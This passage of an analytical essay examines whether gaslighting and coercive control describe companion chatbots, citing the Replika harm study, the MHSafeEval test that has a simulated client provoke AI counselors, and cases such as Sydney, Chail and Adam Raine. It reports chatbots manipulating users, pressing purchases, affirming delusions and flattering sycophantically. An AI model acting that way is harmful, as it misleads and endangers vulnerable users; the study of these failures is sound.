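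The reply works well for the Replika user who kept refusing, because telling a product to stop is not misusing it. The comparison with a human is weaker. It shows that the conduct is of a seriously harmful type, which hardly anyone disputes, but not that it is still abuse when no human does it. McGlynn and colleagues note that one app in the farewell study, a well-being product called Flourish, used none of the manipulative tactics. Companies can therefore avoid this behavior, which makes it harder for those that don't to blame their users.

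### The Replika taxonomy

Much of the vocabulary comes from an earlier study of a single app. For *The Dark Side of AI Companionship*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) collected six years of posts, up to March 2023, from the largest Reddit forum for Replika users. From the screenshots in many of these posts, they extracted 35,390 conversation excerpts by 10,149 users. They started with existing lists of AI harms, such as financial loss, but found that these missed manipulation, sexual harassment and infidelity, so they added categories from research on human relationships.

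Two researchers coded 2,000 randomly chosen excerpts, and OpenAI's GPT-4o coded the rest. They counted harmful behavior by Replika in roughly 10,300 excerpts, or 29 percent, and sorted it into six kinds.

| Kind of harm | Excerpts | Share of harmful excerpts | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment and violence | 3,539 | 34.3% | Unwanted sexual advances, simulated assaults |
| Relational transgression | 2,676 | 25.9% | Disregard, control, manipulation, infidelity |
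| False or misleading information | 1,931 | 18.7% | Claiming to have human experiences |
| Verbal abuse and hate | 972 | 9.4% | Calling the user a failure |
| Substance abuse and self-harm | 772 | 7.4% | Encouraging drug use |
| Privacy violations | 424 | 4.1% | Implying that it watches the user |

These figures do not measure how often Replika behaved badly, because people post the conversations that amuse or upset them. GPT-4o may also have overcounted harm. The human coders found harm in 454 of their 2,000 excerpts, about 23 percent, noticeably below the overall rate.

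The behaviors closest to relational abuse, control (639 excerpts) and manipulation (365), together make up just under 3 percent of everything the team collected. In one case of control, a user asked whether to leave work early, and Replika said yes, because the user wanted to spend more time with it. The team counted gaslighting under manipulation rather than separately, together with emotional blackmail and pressure to make in-app purchases. The printed example of manipulation is Replika asking for a necklace that the user couldn't afford.

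The most common relational transgression was disregard, with 1,358 excerpts. When one user mentioned that their daughter had been bullied, Replika replied that it was Monday and time to get back to work. This would be callous coming from a husband, but in a chatbot of that period it looks more like a failure to keep track of the conversation, although the user was still angry.

Zhang and colleagues also assign the chatbot one of four roles, depending on who started the harmful behavior and how directly the chatbot took part. The chatbot is a "perpetrator" if it starts the behavior and carries it out, such as by insulting a user unprompted. It is an "instigator" if it introduces something harmful for the user to do, such as taking drugs. If the user starts the behavior, the chatbot is a "facilitator" if it joins in or helps, and an "enabler" if it only approves or fails to object. They do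 not report how often each role occurred, so the study does not show how much of the harm Replika started.

### Patterns that single messages hide

McGlynn and colleagues explain that content filters usually judge each message separately, so a conversation can do serious harm even though every line in it passes. Evan Stark saw the same weakness in the law, which treated abuse as a series of separate incidents. "You're leaving already?" is an ordinary message, but it becomes a problem if a chatbot sends it every night for months to someone who has stopped seeing friends. Replika's maker has written that one of its safety methods worked reasonably well in short contexts, but makes no such claim for long ones. Concepts from abuse research could help developers decide which sequences to look for.

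Lee, Achananuparp and colleagues (2026), in *MHSafeEval*, applied this in a test for AI counselors. They combined Zhang and colleagues' four roles with seven kinds of harm to get 28 harmful behaviors to test for. One of the seven is gaslighting, defined as distorting or invalidating the user's lived experience. A language model played a therapy client, using one of 58 psychological profiles, and talked with the AI counselor for up to ten turns. The same model then rated the harm from 1 to 5. If the counselor had done nothing wrong, the system revised the client's approach and tried again, up to five times.

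All eight counselor models failed most of the time. After the revisions, the judge found gaslighting in 93 to 100 percent of the conversations that aimed at it, depending on the model, up from 38 to 90 percent on the first attempt. When the team removed the back-and-forth, the overall failure rate fell from 98 to 50 percent for GPT-3.5, from 92 to about 15 percent for Llama 3.1, and from 98 to 16 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Some of that drop is to be expected, since a counselor that replies ten times has more chances to fail than one that replies once. Still, a test of single replies would have made Llama and Gemini look far safer than they were in long conversations.

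The gaslighting figures are not very reliable. The simulated client was trying to provoke failures, and even a score of 2, labeled "minimal concern", counted as a failure. In an example at that level, a client says that coworkers are deliberately leaving them out of meetings, and the counselor sympathizes but gently suggests there might be other explanations. A competent therapist might give the same reply. The definition is partly at fault, because it doesn't take into account whether the counselor had good reason to question the client's view. A second AI judge agreed with the first on whether a reply was harmful only 41 to 62 percent of the time, depending on the counselor model, which is about the rate expected from coin flips. The team also didn't test the largest models, so the results are a poor guide to the best current assistants.

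An example at level 4 supports the concept better. The client says that their partner reads their messages and has now started checking their location. The counselor replies that noticing such things so often might be part of a pattern in how the client experiences the relationship. The reply is polite, and an ordinary filter would not catch it, but it encourages someone who may be describing coercive control to doubt their accurate observations. A developer who knew what gaslighting was would be more likely to spot the problem.

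### Role-play that the user asked for

Many users of companion chatbots want drama. If someone sets up a story about a jealous vampire and the vampire then behaves jealously, it would be a mistake to call this abuse, because the chatbot is playing the part the user asked for.

This objection undermines part of the Replika count. Zhang and colleagues include simulated violence, crime and drug use among the harms, and most of the physical aggression occurred in role-play. In one popular game on the forum, users handed Replika a virtual weapon to see what it would do. Physical aggression, antisocial behavior and substance abuse together make up more than a fifth of the harmful excerpts. The published categories do not separate the excerpts that were games from those that were not.

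*Invisible No More* handles this better. McGlynn and colleagues put scenes the user started in a separate category, "chatbot-simulated" abuse. Their main worry there is that acting out rape or incest may make users more accepting of it in real life, though they offer little evidence on how often this happens. That would be a harm to other people, not a reason to think that the chatbot abused the user.

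But agreeing to a story doesn't mean agreeing to whatever comes next, and people can change their minds. In another excerpt from the Replika study, a user typed that they had fallen to the ground, and Replika responded by shooting them in the head and describing what it would do to the corpse. The user was plainly shocked. Human partners who act out violent scenes often agree on a safeword so that either can stop the scene. McGlynn and colleagues found no comparable mechanism in the published safeguards for ChatGPT or Replika. Replika's system sorts messages into safe, unsafe, romantic, insult and self-harm, and none of these labels identifies a wish to stop. A chatbot may therefore treat a real refusal as another line in the story.

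Any role-play should therefore be judged by whether the user chose the content and could end it. The woman whose companion told her to change her dress had not chosen a possessive boyfriend, because another user had written the character. If the user is a child, consent to a sexual scene is no defense.

### Calling software a perpetrator

A deeper objection is that these taxonomies assume what they should show. Zhang and colleagues list as assumptions that people perceive AI systems as human-like and that such systems can take on roles in causing harm. They took some of their categories from research on human couples and then reported that Replika's behavior mirrors toxic human relationships, a conclusion their choice of categories made likely. When a user wanted to drink heavily and Replika replied that it would be a pleasure to help, they wrote that its intention to support the behavior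 was "evident". Inferring an intention from those words requires further argument.

McGlynn and colleagues are more careful but inconsistent. They chose "driven" because it describes acts without assigning responsibility, yet they define the category as one in which the chatbot is the "initiator and perpetrator". In their legal analysis, they write that asking what a chatbot intended or knew is at odds with how such machines work. *MHSafeEval* has a different problem, because a perpetrator is supposed to start the harm, but the test assigns that role in advance and has the simulated client try to elicit the harm.

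Defenders can give up the word "perpetrator" and keep most of its content. A reader can check whether the chatbot or the user first brought up a topic, and whether the chatbot produced the harmful material itself or merely approved of it. These checks require the full transcript rather than a cropped screenshot, but they don't require a view about minds. "Unprompted and direct" would describe the same conduct without suggesting that someone inside the software is guilty.

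These researchers still want to hold the software's makers responsible. McGlynn and colleagues aim their proposed legal reforms mainly at the companies and people who release dangerous chatbots. Zhang and colleagues write that a perpetrating AI bears the highest degree of responsibility, but they also call for developers and organizations to be accountable for it. They trace instigation to developers' design choices, and facilitating and enabling to a lack of safeguards. All four roles therefore lead back to the company, and they differ in practice in what it has to fix. If its chatbot insults people unprompted, the company should look at the training data and the model. If the chatbot goes along with a user's plan to hurt themselves, the company needs a way to recognize and interrupt such conversations.

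## The view that these concepts distort the harm

Defenders of the abuse vocabulary can drop the word "perpetrator" without losing much, but critics think the vocabulary is harder to separate from the idea of an abuser. They have two separate objections. The first is that gaslighting is something a person does to another person for reasons of their own, and a chatbot conversation contains no such person. The second, which would hold even if chatbots had minds, is that gaslighters contradict and belittle people, whereas many of the users who were harmed most had a chatbot that agreed with them.

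### What a gaslighter wants

The philosopher Kate Abramson's 2014 paper, *Turning Up the Lights on Gaslighting*, which McDonald quotes, is the most influential account of a gaslighter's motives. It describes gaslighting as emotional manipulation in which someone tries, "consciously or not", to make another person feel that her reactions, memories or beliefs are "not just mistaken, but utterly without grounds". The gaslighter can't bear disagreement. Winning one argument wouldn't satisfy him, because she could disagree again, so he tries to leave her "nowhere left to stand from which to disagree".

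Abramson (2024), in *On Gaslighting*, adds that the gaslighter wants his target both to feel incapable of sound judgment and to become so. Most gaslighters, unlike Gregory, the husband in the 1944 film *Gaslight*, are not consciously trying to drive anyone mad. A man who has never admitted to himself why he keeps telling his wife that she imagines things can still be a gaslighter, provided that he wants her to feel and become incapable of sound judgment.

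In one scene of *Gaslight*, Gregory hides a picture and insists that his wife, Paula, took it. He sends her upstairs, where she finds it, and then tells her that she is too unwell to go to the theater. She collapses in tears, unsure whether she is sane, but she still doesn't believe that she took the picture. For Abramson, this is what being gaslit is like, whereas brainwashing gives the victim new beliefs. She also holds that gaslighting takes time and works through dealings between people, so slipping Paula a drug that made her feel mad wouldn't count. Kirkus Reviews' *On Gaslighting* quotes a blunt version of this point: "people gaslight, social structures don't". The remark is aimed at theorists who apply the word to institutions, but the same reasoning seems to exclude chatbots.

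Some writers hold that anyone who unfairly doubts another person's word is gaslighting them, whatever the intention. Abramson replies that strangers on the internet dismiss everything women philosophers report about sexism, and that this has annoyed her but never made her doubt her sanity. Ordinary words like "dismissive" already describe this behavior, and Fricker's term "testimonial injustice" covers cases that involve prejudice. People needed the word "gaslighting" to describe attempts to stop a person from taking herself seriously.

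When Sydney insisted that the year was 2022 and suggested that the user's phone was faulty, it wrote something close to what Gregory might have said. On Abramson's account, though, this would be gaslighting only if Sydney minded that the user disagreed. A program that has learned from many written quarrels can continue one without minding how it ends. Abramson's phrase "consciously or not" doesn't remove the requirement, since even an unconscious wish has to belong to someone who has wishes.

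McDonald notes that underlying desires are hard to observe, and prefers to ask whether the conduct functions to undermine self-trust. On that test, it seems chatbots could still count as gaslighters, but McDonald also requires the gaslighter to misrepresent something deliberately, so an honest mistake about the date would not count. Accounts that drop intention altogether make gaslighting easier to identify, but Kirk-Giannini warns that some of them risk counting far too much as gaslighting.

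A chatbot that plans, meets an obstacle and tries another route has goals in at least a thin sense. But having the goal of finishing a task is very different from needing one particular person to give up her standing to object, and the Sydney screenshots give little reason to think that the program had that need.

### Domination and the Sydney conversation

Bagnoli (2023), in *Normative Isolation*, calls domination the "constitutive aim" of gaslighting, meaning the aim that makes it gaslighting and not some other kind of mistreatment. Gaslighting succeeds when the victim gives in because she has lost her self-respect, which for Bagnoli is her sense that she is entitled, as an equal, to make claims on other people, not her opinion of her achievements. In the film *Gaslight*, Gregory and Paula start as equals. He offers her evidence, as equals do when they disagree, but he has faked it, and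 every failure he blames on her becomes a reason to let him take charge, until she sees his domination as protection.

Bagnoli's account fits chatbots better than her word "aim" suggests, because her argument does not depend on gaslighting being intentional. She allows that gaslighters may deceive themselves or believe they are acting for the victim's good. The account is still difficult to apply to chatbots because she claims that gaslighting works through emotional appeals from one person to another, made while the two appear to be exchanging reasons.

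Monti (2026), in *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models*, argues that chatbots don't take part in exchanges of that kind. According to the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, whom Monti follows, people who speak in earnest implicitly vouch that what they say is true, that it is appropriate between them and the listener, and that they mean it. Monti thinks a chatbot can vouch for none of these, because it has no experience of the world, no place among peers and no inner states. Philosophers disagree about whether chatbots have inner states, but the point about peers doesn't depend on that. Monti still sees a danger of domination. If people come to describe their own needs in words that chatbots supply, whoever deploys the chatbots may gain power over what people can think to want. It would then be the deployer who dominates people, with the chatbot as an instrument.

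In *Can AI Gaslight You?*, the psychologist Robin Stern (2023) found "concrete examples of gaslighting behavior" in the conversation in which Sydney told the reporter Kevin Roose that he was not happily married. But she did not think it amounted to an abusive gaslighting relationship, because it lasted only about two hours and had a definite end.

This verdict gives critics only limited support, because Stern based it on the length of the conversation and not on Sydney's lack of a mind. She writes that gaslighting differs from ordinary anxiety because another "entity" is actively trying to make you second-guess yourself, and she names Sydney as that entity. By her reasoning, a chatbot that kept this up for months might qualify. Stern also imagines a chatbot telling a teenager that their friends aren't real friends and that the chatbot is. According to the Raine family's complaint, ChatGPT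 later told Adam Raine something similar about his brother. Abramson would presumably still ask what ChatGPT wanted from Adam before calling this gaslighting.

### Talk without regard for truth

If a chatbot isn't trying to undermine anyone, one explanation for its false statements comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's essay *On Bullshit* (1986). A liar keeps track of the truth to lead people away from it, while a bullshitter doesn't care what the truth is. In the passage that Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* reprints, Frankfurt writes that the bullshitter "may not deceive us, or even intend to do so" about the facts, but he does hide what he is up to.

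*ChatGPT is bullshit* (Hicks, Humphries and Slater, 2024) distinguishes hard bullshit, which requires an attempt to deceive the listener about what the speaker is doing, from soft bullshit, which requires only a lack of concern for truth. The paper argues that ChatGPT's output is at least soft bullshit, because such programs cannot be concerned with truth. This description fits Sydney better than a comparison with Gregory, who knows that the lights are dimming. Sydney gave the correct date and then, when the user objected, a wrong year, as one might expect from a program that continues a quarrel without keeping track of the facts.

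The word "bullshit" has the same problem as the word it would replace. A blog post, *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?*, objects that Frankfurt's concept does not apply to something that isn't an agent. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) instead treats AI systems as agents that can bullshit in Frankfurt's full sense. It introduces an index of indifference to truth and reports that training on human ratings is associated with more indifference and more paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. If training can change how indifferent these programs are to truth, saying that they "cannot be concerned with truth" is too simple, even if none of them cares about truth as a person might.

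A speaker who is indifferent to the facts could still be gaslighting someone. A husband who tells his wife she left the door unlocked may not care whether she did, so long as she apologizes. He is then both bullshitting and gaslighting her. To show that a chatbot isn't gaslighting, critics have to show that it has no aims regarding the user, which doesn't follow from its indifference to the facts.

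### Characters in a story

Other philosophers compare chatbots to fiction. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, argues that their outputs are "literally meaningless but fictionally meaningful". On this view, users make believe that the program is talking to them, and they can learn real things by doing so. In the same way, someone can learn where a town is from hearing that it lies on the heel of the Italian boot, without believing that Italy is a boot.

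Neuroscience News reports the philosopher Tom Roberts's version, in which chatbots are lovable fictional characters. Roberts thinks this explains why people who confide in a chatbot for months have few qualms about wiping its memory and don't worry that it is bored while they are away. That is probably true of many users, though one woman who donated her chats to Nguyen and colleagues felt guilty about neglecting her companion.

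In the film, Gregory gaslights Paula, but Charles Boyer, who played Gregory, did not gaslight Ingrid Bergman, who played Paula. On the fiction account, a user who complains of gaslighting by a chatbot confuses the character with the actor, and a chatbot's character has no actor behind it. The companion that told a young woman not to wear her dress would be a possessive boyfriend only within the story.

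Friend and Goffin (2025), in *Chatbot-fictionalism and empathetic AI*, accept that the comparison with interactive fiction offers some insight, but deny that it settles the ethical worries about emotional dependency, exploitation, loss of autonomy and delusion. The recorded cases support them. Bergman had read the script and could go home in the evening, whereas the woman on Character.AI had not read the description of the character. Her story was also about a real dress and a real party, so obeying the fictional boyfriend meant changing her clothes. Michael Lines, who came to believe during a manic episode that ChatGPT was God, was no longer playing a game. The fiction account works best for users who keep the story separate from their lives, and those users probably face the least risk.

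### Users whose chatbots agreed with them

The second objection starts from cases like that of Lines. A gaslighter tells people that they are crazy. According to her family, Christian Madison was losing touch with reality when ChatGPT told her that she was not delusional but prophetic. Gaslighting makes people trust themselves too little, but she seems to have been too sure of a false belief.

In *Hallucinating with AI*, Osler (2025), a philosopher at the University of Exeter, proposes a different description. She thinks people can hallucinate with AI, in addition to the more familiar problem of AI "hallucinating" at them by making up facts. She uses "hallucination" and "delusion" loosely, for beliefs, memories and stories about oneself that depart from reality, whether or not the person is ill.

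The argument relies on distributed cognition, the theory that thinking can be spread across people and the things they use. Its best-known example is Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes a museum's address in a notebook and looks it up when he needs it. The notebook does for him what memory does for others. Osler treats this as a matter of degree. A thing becomes more a part of someone's thinking the more constantly they consult it, the more they trust it and the more it is tailored to them. A chatbot that stores past conversations can rank high on all three counts.

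People also think with one another. A married couple may piece together a holiday that neither could recall alone, or may talk each other into a false memory without ill will. One of them may also gaslight the other. Osler mentions both failures, so in her framework gaslighting is the malicious form of a failure that can also happen innocently.

With a chatbot, the error may come from either the user or the chatbot. Osler imagines Otto asking one for his favorite places in New York and getting a list that includes a nonexistent museum. If the chatbot adds a generated picture of him there, he may come to remember a visit he never made.

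In her main example, the error came from the user. Jaswant Singh Chail believed he was an assassin from the *Star Wars* films and planned to kill Queen Elizabeth II in revenge for a massacre by British troops in 1919. In December 2021 he discussed the plan with his Replika girlfriend, Sarai, which told him he was "very well trained". When he asked whether it still loved him, it replied, "Absolutely I do." On Christmas Day he climbed into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow. Police arrested him, doctors found that he was psychotic, and a court later sentenced him for treason.

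Chail could have written his plans in a diary, but unlike a diary, the chatbot replied. Osler stresses that people rely on one another to check what is real. When she hears a ringing noise, she asks her partner whether they hear it too, in case it is her tinnitus. The chatbot answered Chail's questions in a girlfriend's voice, but its answers were based only on what he had told it. Osler makes the same point by telling Claude an invented story about her mother hiding an inheritance in a Swiss vault. Claude treats the story as true and suggests talking to her mother and hiring a lawyer. Such replies feel like a second opinion but largely repeat the user's own.

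Psychiatrists have long observed that people with delusions seldom act on them. Osler suggests that Sarai's agreement may have made Chail's mission feel shared, and so helped to turn his belief into an attack. She calls this speculative. One case can't establish it, and deluded people attacked public figures long before there were chatbots.

Psychiatry has an older concept of shared delusion, or folie à deux, which the French physicians Lasègue and Falret described in 1877. Typically, one person is deluded and someone close to them comes to share the belief. The second person is often dependent on the first and cut off from others. Doctors usually try to separate the two, and the second person may then recover. The comparison fits Chail poorly, because he was the deluded one and Sarai's replies affirmed his delusion. Deleting the app would have ended the encouragement but not his psychosis.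 The comparison may fit Eugene Torres better. He had no history of mental illness but came to believe that he was trapped in a false reality after talking to ChatGPT about whether the world is a simulation. If the conversations produced the belief, stopping them might do more good than it would have done for Chail.

Osler herself compares chatbots to cults and conspiracy groups, which can also sustain a delusion. A believer has to seek out such a group, while a chatbot is already on their phone and tends to agree with them.

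This objection is stronger against "gaslighting" than against "coercive control". Abusive partners often flatter people and take their side, especially against their families, so ChatGPT's warmth towards Adam Raine doesn't count against the comparison. Agreement and gaslighting can also occur together. ChatGPT affirmed Lines's delusion and, in doing so, overrode his doubts about it.

### What a clinician or a designer would do differently

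A clinician treating a victim of gaslighting would try to rebuild her trust in her own perceptions, perhaps by going back over the times she was right and naming the abuse. According to the New York Journal of Books review of *On Gaslighting*, Abramson considers the ability to name the experience an "incalculable" necessity in recovery. But encouraging a man in a manic episode to trust his perceptions could be fatal if he believes that he is Jesus. Osler does not offer a treatment plan, but her account points to a different approach. The clinician would treat any underlying illness, ask what the patient had been telling the chatbot and what it had confirmed, and help him check his beliefs with other people instead.

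The opposite mistake is also possible. One woman in the donated conversations objected that her chatbot kept blaming her emotional patterns for her relationship trouble. A clinician looking only for delusions might treat her complaint as a symptom and make her doubt herself further. Both approaches favor bringing in other people. Bagnoli gives outsiders a large part in restoring a victim's standing but notes that they can also do damage, as the housemaid in the film does when she believes Gregory's story that Paula is mad.

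The two descriptions suggest opposite designs. A team worried about gaslighting might train a chatbot to give way when a user insists on something and never to question the user's grip on reality. A team worried about shared delusion would train it to hold its ground and ask questions. The first chatbot would have accepted both that the year was 2023 and that Lines was Jesus. Designers should want a chatbot that yields to good reasons and not to persistence, though this is much easier to achieve when the disagreement is about the date than when it is about someone's marriage.

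Osler expects better safeguards, built-in fact-checking and less sycophancy to help somewhat. But fact-checking can't establish what a user's mother is like or who was unreasonable in a family argument. A chatbot that challenged every such statement would be unusable, though chatbots could at least mention that they have only the user's side.

Osler also doubts that companies will discourage intimate conversations, because these build the attachment that brings people back. Users can also press companies to make chatbots warmer. According to ScienceBlog's *When Chatbots Join the Delusion*, OpenAI designed ChatGPT-5 to be less agreeable, then quickly announced plans to make it "warmer and friendlier" after a backlash.

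### The cost of expecting gaslighting

A chatbot that disagrees more will sometimes upset people, and they may call it gaslighting whether they are right or wrong. Munch-Jurisic, in *Are you gaslighting me?*, argues that people who have suffered repeated gaslighting can develop a habit of expecting it whenever someone challenges them. The habit is partly physical, so it is hard to control in the moment. The heart speeds up and the face reddens before the other person has finished speaking. A concept that Fricker's admirers hoped would help people understand their experience can then stop them from hearing useful criticism.

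Munch-Jurisic's main example is an argument between Simone de Beauvoir and Jean-Paul Sartre when both were students in Paris. For three hours in the Luxembourg Gardens, he took apart a moral theory she had devised. "I'm no longer sure what I think, or even if I think at all," she wrote. Abramson lists this as an example of gaslighting, and Fricker sees testimonial injustice in it. But Beauvoir's memoir describes the argument as a blow to her arrogance that made her future feel harder but also "more real". Munch-Jurisic thinks Beauvoir would have learned less if she had dismissed Sartre as a gaslighter.

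A second example comes from Elena Ferrante's novel *The Story of a New Name*. The narrator, a porter's daughter from Naples, leaves a university entrance examination in Pisa certain that she has talked nonsense and isn't clever. She then learns that she has passed and won a full scholarship. Munch-Jurisic concludes that the professors were testing her, though they sounded harsh and condescending.

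These examples prove less than they are meant to. Both women succeeded, and a student driven out of university by such treatment would be less likely to write a celebrated memoir. The narrator passed the examination, but that doesn't show that the professors treated her fairly. Neither woman had the word "gaslighting", so their stories can't show that the word does harm. Munch-Jurisic concedes in a note that Beauvoir might have gained from her argument with Sartre even if he was gaslighting her.

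The worry is still reasonable when applied to chatbots. People who take a chatbot's gentle doubts as gaslighting lose the kind of challenge that Chail never got from Sarai. If enough users complain, the company may stop the chatbot from challenging anyone.

Munch-Jurisic herself gives the best reply, which is that people who expect gaslighting in a hostile setting are usually right, and giving others the benefit of the doubt can be too risky. She calls the habit a "burdened virtue", a defense that people develop because others have mistreated them, and she holds the setting responsible for it. A woman who has just left a controlling husband has good reason to be wary when an app tells her that she is overreacting. She also loses little by ignoring it if she has friends who will tell her when she is wrong. Users who have made a chatbot their main confidant lose more by ignoring it, since they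 may have nobody else to disagree with them.

### Seeing a mind in the machine

Critics also worry that the language of abuse makes people more likely to believe that a chatbot has a mind. Hicks and colleagues write that descriptions of new technology, including metaphors, guide how policymakers and the public understand it. "Gaslighting" suggests someone who knows the truth and hides it. A user who thinks in those terms may plead with the chatbot, try to work out what it wants or wait for it to apologize, when closing the account would do more good. Hearing that the program is malicious could also strengthen the belief of someone who already half believes it is conscious.

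This is plausible, but the remark about metaphors is general, and only an experiment could show whether the word "gaslighting" has this effect. People also respond to chatbots socially before anyone calls the chatbots abusive. The word may even help users step back, since someone who says "this app is gaslighting me" has at least stopped taking the app's version of events for granted.

The alternative terms, such as "bullshit" and "sycophancy", also describe human behaviour. The philosophers Gunkel and Coghlan, whose argument Osler reports, raise this objection to replacing "hallucination" with "bullshit". They defend metaphors for chatbots and think some are more apt than others. Osler is inclined to judge a metaphor by how well it helps people understand the dangers, and to use several because each brings out something different. By that standard, "gaslighting" fairly describes what Sydney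 wrote about the year, though not Sydney's motives. It is a poor description of what Sarai wrote to Chail. A user who wants to avoid the question of motive can report that the chatbot told her she was imagining things when she wasn't.

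## The view that the company is the abuser

Claire Boine, a law researcher who studies AI companions, says in Scientific American's *What Are AI Chatbot Companions Doing to Our Mental Health?* (2025) that companions do things that "would be considered abusive" between people. When she tried Replika, it messaged her two minutes after she downloaded the app: "I miss you. Can I send you a selfie?" She says the companies use techniques known to make technology more addictive. The magazine's example is a random delay before replies, since unpredictable rewards keep people hooked.

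Critics of the abuse vocabulary object that the chatbot has no motive, but on a third view the relevant motive is the company's. Replika's message about missing someone it had met two minutes earlier is probably better explained by the company wanting new users to feel wanted than by anything Replika felt. The company chooses what to optimize, sees how users respond, and controls the companion's memory, price and continued existence. Suppose a man hires an actor to court a lonely woman by text, and rewrites the script every week to keep whichever lines made her pay. The man has wronged her even if the actor feels nothing for her.

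### Control through intimacy

Fraser and colleagues' version of this view starts with companies' financial incentives. Investors have put billions of dollars into generative AI and expect a return. Users who feel attached to a chatbot give it their attention, keep coming back and disclose personal information, all of which is valuable to the provider. Companies therefore have reason to encourage attachment by making chatbots constantly available and affirming, and they often market companions to lonely or grieving people. The companies collect the revenue, while users, families and public services deal with the resulting distress and isolation.

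Such a company controls intimacy because it decides how affectionate the companion is. Fraser and colleagues also claim that this intimacy gives the company power over how users see themselves, whom they rely on and what they expect from other people.

A case in the Chinese magazine Sixth Tone shows how this might work. On the day OpenAI retired GPT-4o, a woman known online as SkeweredKebab held a funeral for the chatbot, which she considered her digital husband. She had wanted to cancel her subscription after that, but she said the chatbot had asked her to think of the next model as their child, and she reluctantly subscribed to it. Nothing suggests that OpenAI planned this reply, but the company still earned money from her attachment without anyone there having to persuade her.

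Fraser and colleagues write that the pattern "does not require malicious intent", because the market rewards it anyway. They propose a duty of care in response to the company's power, whatever its motives. They studied laws and company policies but did not measure what providers do to users, so they make a good case that companies have the means and the incentive to exploit attachment, but a weaker case that companies generally do so.

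Teo, Porsdam Mann and Jurcys (2027, in press), in *The Ethical and Legal Complexities of Regulating Companion AI Chatbots*, describe a similar danger they call "intimacy capitalism", in which a company can alter or end a close relationship at will, or charge more once the user depends on it. They contrast it with "surveillance capitalism", Shoshana Zuboff's term for businesses that profit from collecting data on people's behavior. Social media companies earn most of their money from advertising to large audiences, while companion apps usually sell subscriptions and talk to each user where outsiders can't see.

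Under a subscription, a company profits from attachment when a user can't bring herself to cancel. A user who chats until four in the morning pays no more than one who goes to bed, and costs the company more in computing. According to Scientific American, companion apps typically charge $10 to $20 a month, and Replika reserves some relationship types, such as partner or spouse, for paying users. Replika is therefore charging for romance, but at a price users can see in advance. This doesn't show that companies raise prices for users who have become attached, which Teo and colleagues describe only as a possibility. They also concede that an intention to harm "cannot be straightforwardly traced" to the company, because nobody can fully predict what a language model will write.

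### Novels, games and chatbots

In *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* (2026), Voinea, Register and colleagues argue that companies can be responsible without any such intention. The title refers to Goethe's novel *The Sorrows of Young Werther*, whose hero kills himself. After it came out in 1774, there were reports of more suicides among young men. Like Mallory, Voinea and colleagues think people treat chatbots as fictional characters, so they compare chatbot companies with other creators of fiction.

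Goethe chose every word of *Werther*, but after publication he could not alter the copies people had bought or see how they were reacting. Every reader got the same text and could put it down at the end of a chapter. Video game developers have less control over the story, because players decide what to do within the rules, but after release they can update the game and look for patterns in how people play. Riot Games, for instance, used data from *League of Legends* to identify abusive behavior among players and intervene automatically.

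Chatbot users help write the story, which can be about their own lives and can go on all day in an app that looks like the one they use to text their friends. The company sets the chatbot's initial personality and puts some topics off limits, but much of the rest depends on what each user types.

Voinea and colleagues argue that the creator's responsibility grows from novels to games to chatbots, even though the creator decides less and less of the content. They hold people responsible for a harm if a reasonably prudent person could have foreseen it and taken steps to prevent it. Chatbot companies can analyze individual conversations as they happen. They can predict that some users will become dependent, though not which ones. They can also change the chatbot at any time, as OpenAI did in April 2025 when it withdrew an overly sycophantic version of GPT-4o within days of releasing it.

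A company may answer that adults should be able to tell fiction from life, but Voinea and colleagues argue that companies deliberately make this harder. They call the result "leaky" fiction. A line such as "I missed you so much when you didn't write yesterday" draws on the obligations people feel towards one another, and the app has no chapter headings or loading screens to remind users they are in a story.

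Companies may see less than this argument assumes. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that searches through millions of ChatGPT messages and can't keep up with the disturbing ones. Voinea and colleagues acknowledge that automated monitoring often misreads sarcasm and context. But OpenAI decides how big the team is, so a shortage of readers is a poor excuse.

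A larger problem is that this argument shows only that the company is responsible, not that it is the *abuser*. A carmaker that ignores reports of failing brakes is responsible for the crashes, but nobody would say that it abused the drivers. Fraser and colleagues' argument has the same limit. Critics such as Abramson think that gaslighting requires someone who wants to destroy another person's confidence in her own judgment. To answer them, anyone who calls the company the abuser would have to show that a company can want things, and that this one had a desire of that kind.

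### Whether a company can intend dependence

The philosopher Peter French argued in a 1979 paper, *The Corporation as a Moral Person*, that companies have intentions of their own. Each has an internal decision structure, made up of an organization chart showing who decides what and rules for recognizing a decision as the company's. When managers follow these rules, their separate acts amount to a corporate decision made for corporate reasons. For example, one manager may have voted to release a product in the hope of a promotion and another to please a friend, but the company released it to increase sales.

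In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that a group is an agent if it forms beliefs and goals and acts on them in a reasonably consistent way. What the group decides can differ from what most of its members want. Suppose three executives are deciding whether to release a more affectionate companion, and the company's policy is to release any product that is both profitable and safe. Ann thinks it is both. Ben thinks it is profitable but unsafe, and Cara thinks it is safe but unprofitable. If they vote on each question separately, two of the three will say it is profitable and two will say it is safe. The company will then release it under its policy, even though Ben and Cara both think it should not.

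On either account, a company intends dependence if dependence is its goal or its chosen means to a goal. A plan to reduce cancellations by making users feel guilty would count, even if nobody wrote the word "dependence". A company foresees dependence if its tests show that a new version leaves heavy users more isolated and it releases that version anyway because it sells. It ignores dependence if nobody with authority follows up on warnings, or if it avoids the study that would settle the matter. French's account also suggests that an engineer's private concern becomes the company's knowledge only when it is reported to the people who approve releases.

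The evidence made public so far bears more on foresight and neglect than on intention:

- In November 2025, lawyers for six adults and a minor, four of whom had died by suicide, filed seven suits against OpenAI. The plaintiffs allege that it released GPT-4o early despite internal warnings that the model was too sycophantic and psychologically manipulative, according to the Japanese incident list *Remember Who Did What*, which cites the Associated Press. OpenAI called the cases heartbreaking and said it was reviewing the filings. If the warnings existed and reached the people in charge of the release, they would show foresight.
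- An OpenAI employee gave *The New York Times* an internal document whose contents Faisal (2026), in *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals*, summarizes. Nearly half of the chats seeking life advice concerned relationships and other interpersonal problems, and the company's researchers warned that its relationship advice can inflame emotions. This is a leak, not testimony, and it concerns quarrels with other people more than dependence on ChatGPT.
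- Kentucky's complaint against Character.AI cites the help-center email about an abusive chatbot. Whether the company ignored that warning depends on what it did next.

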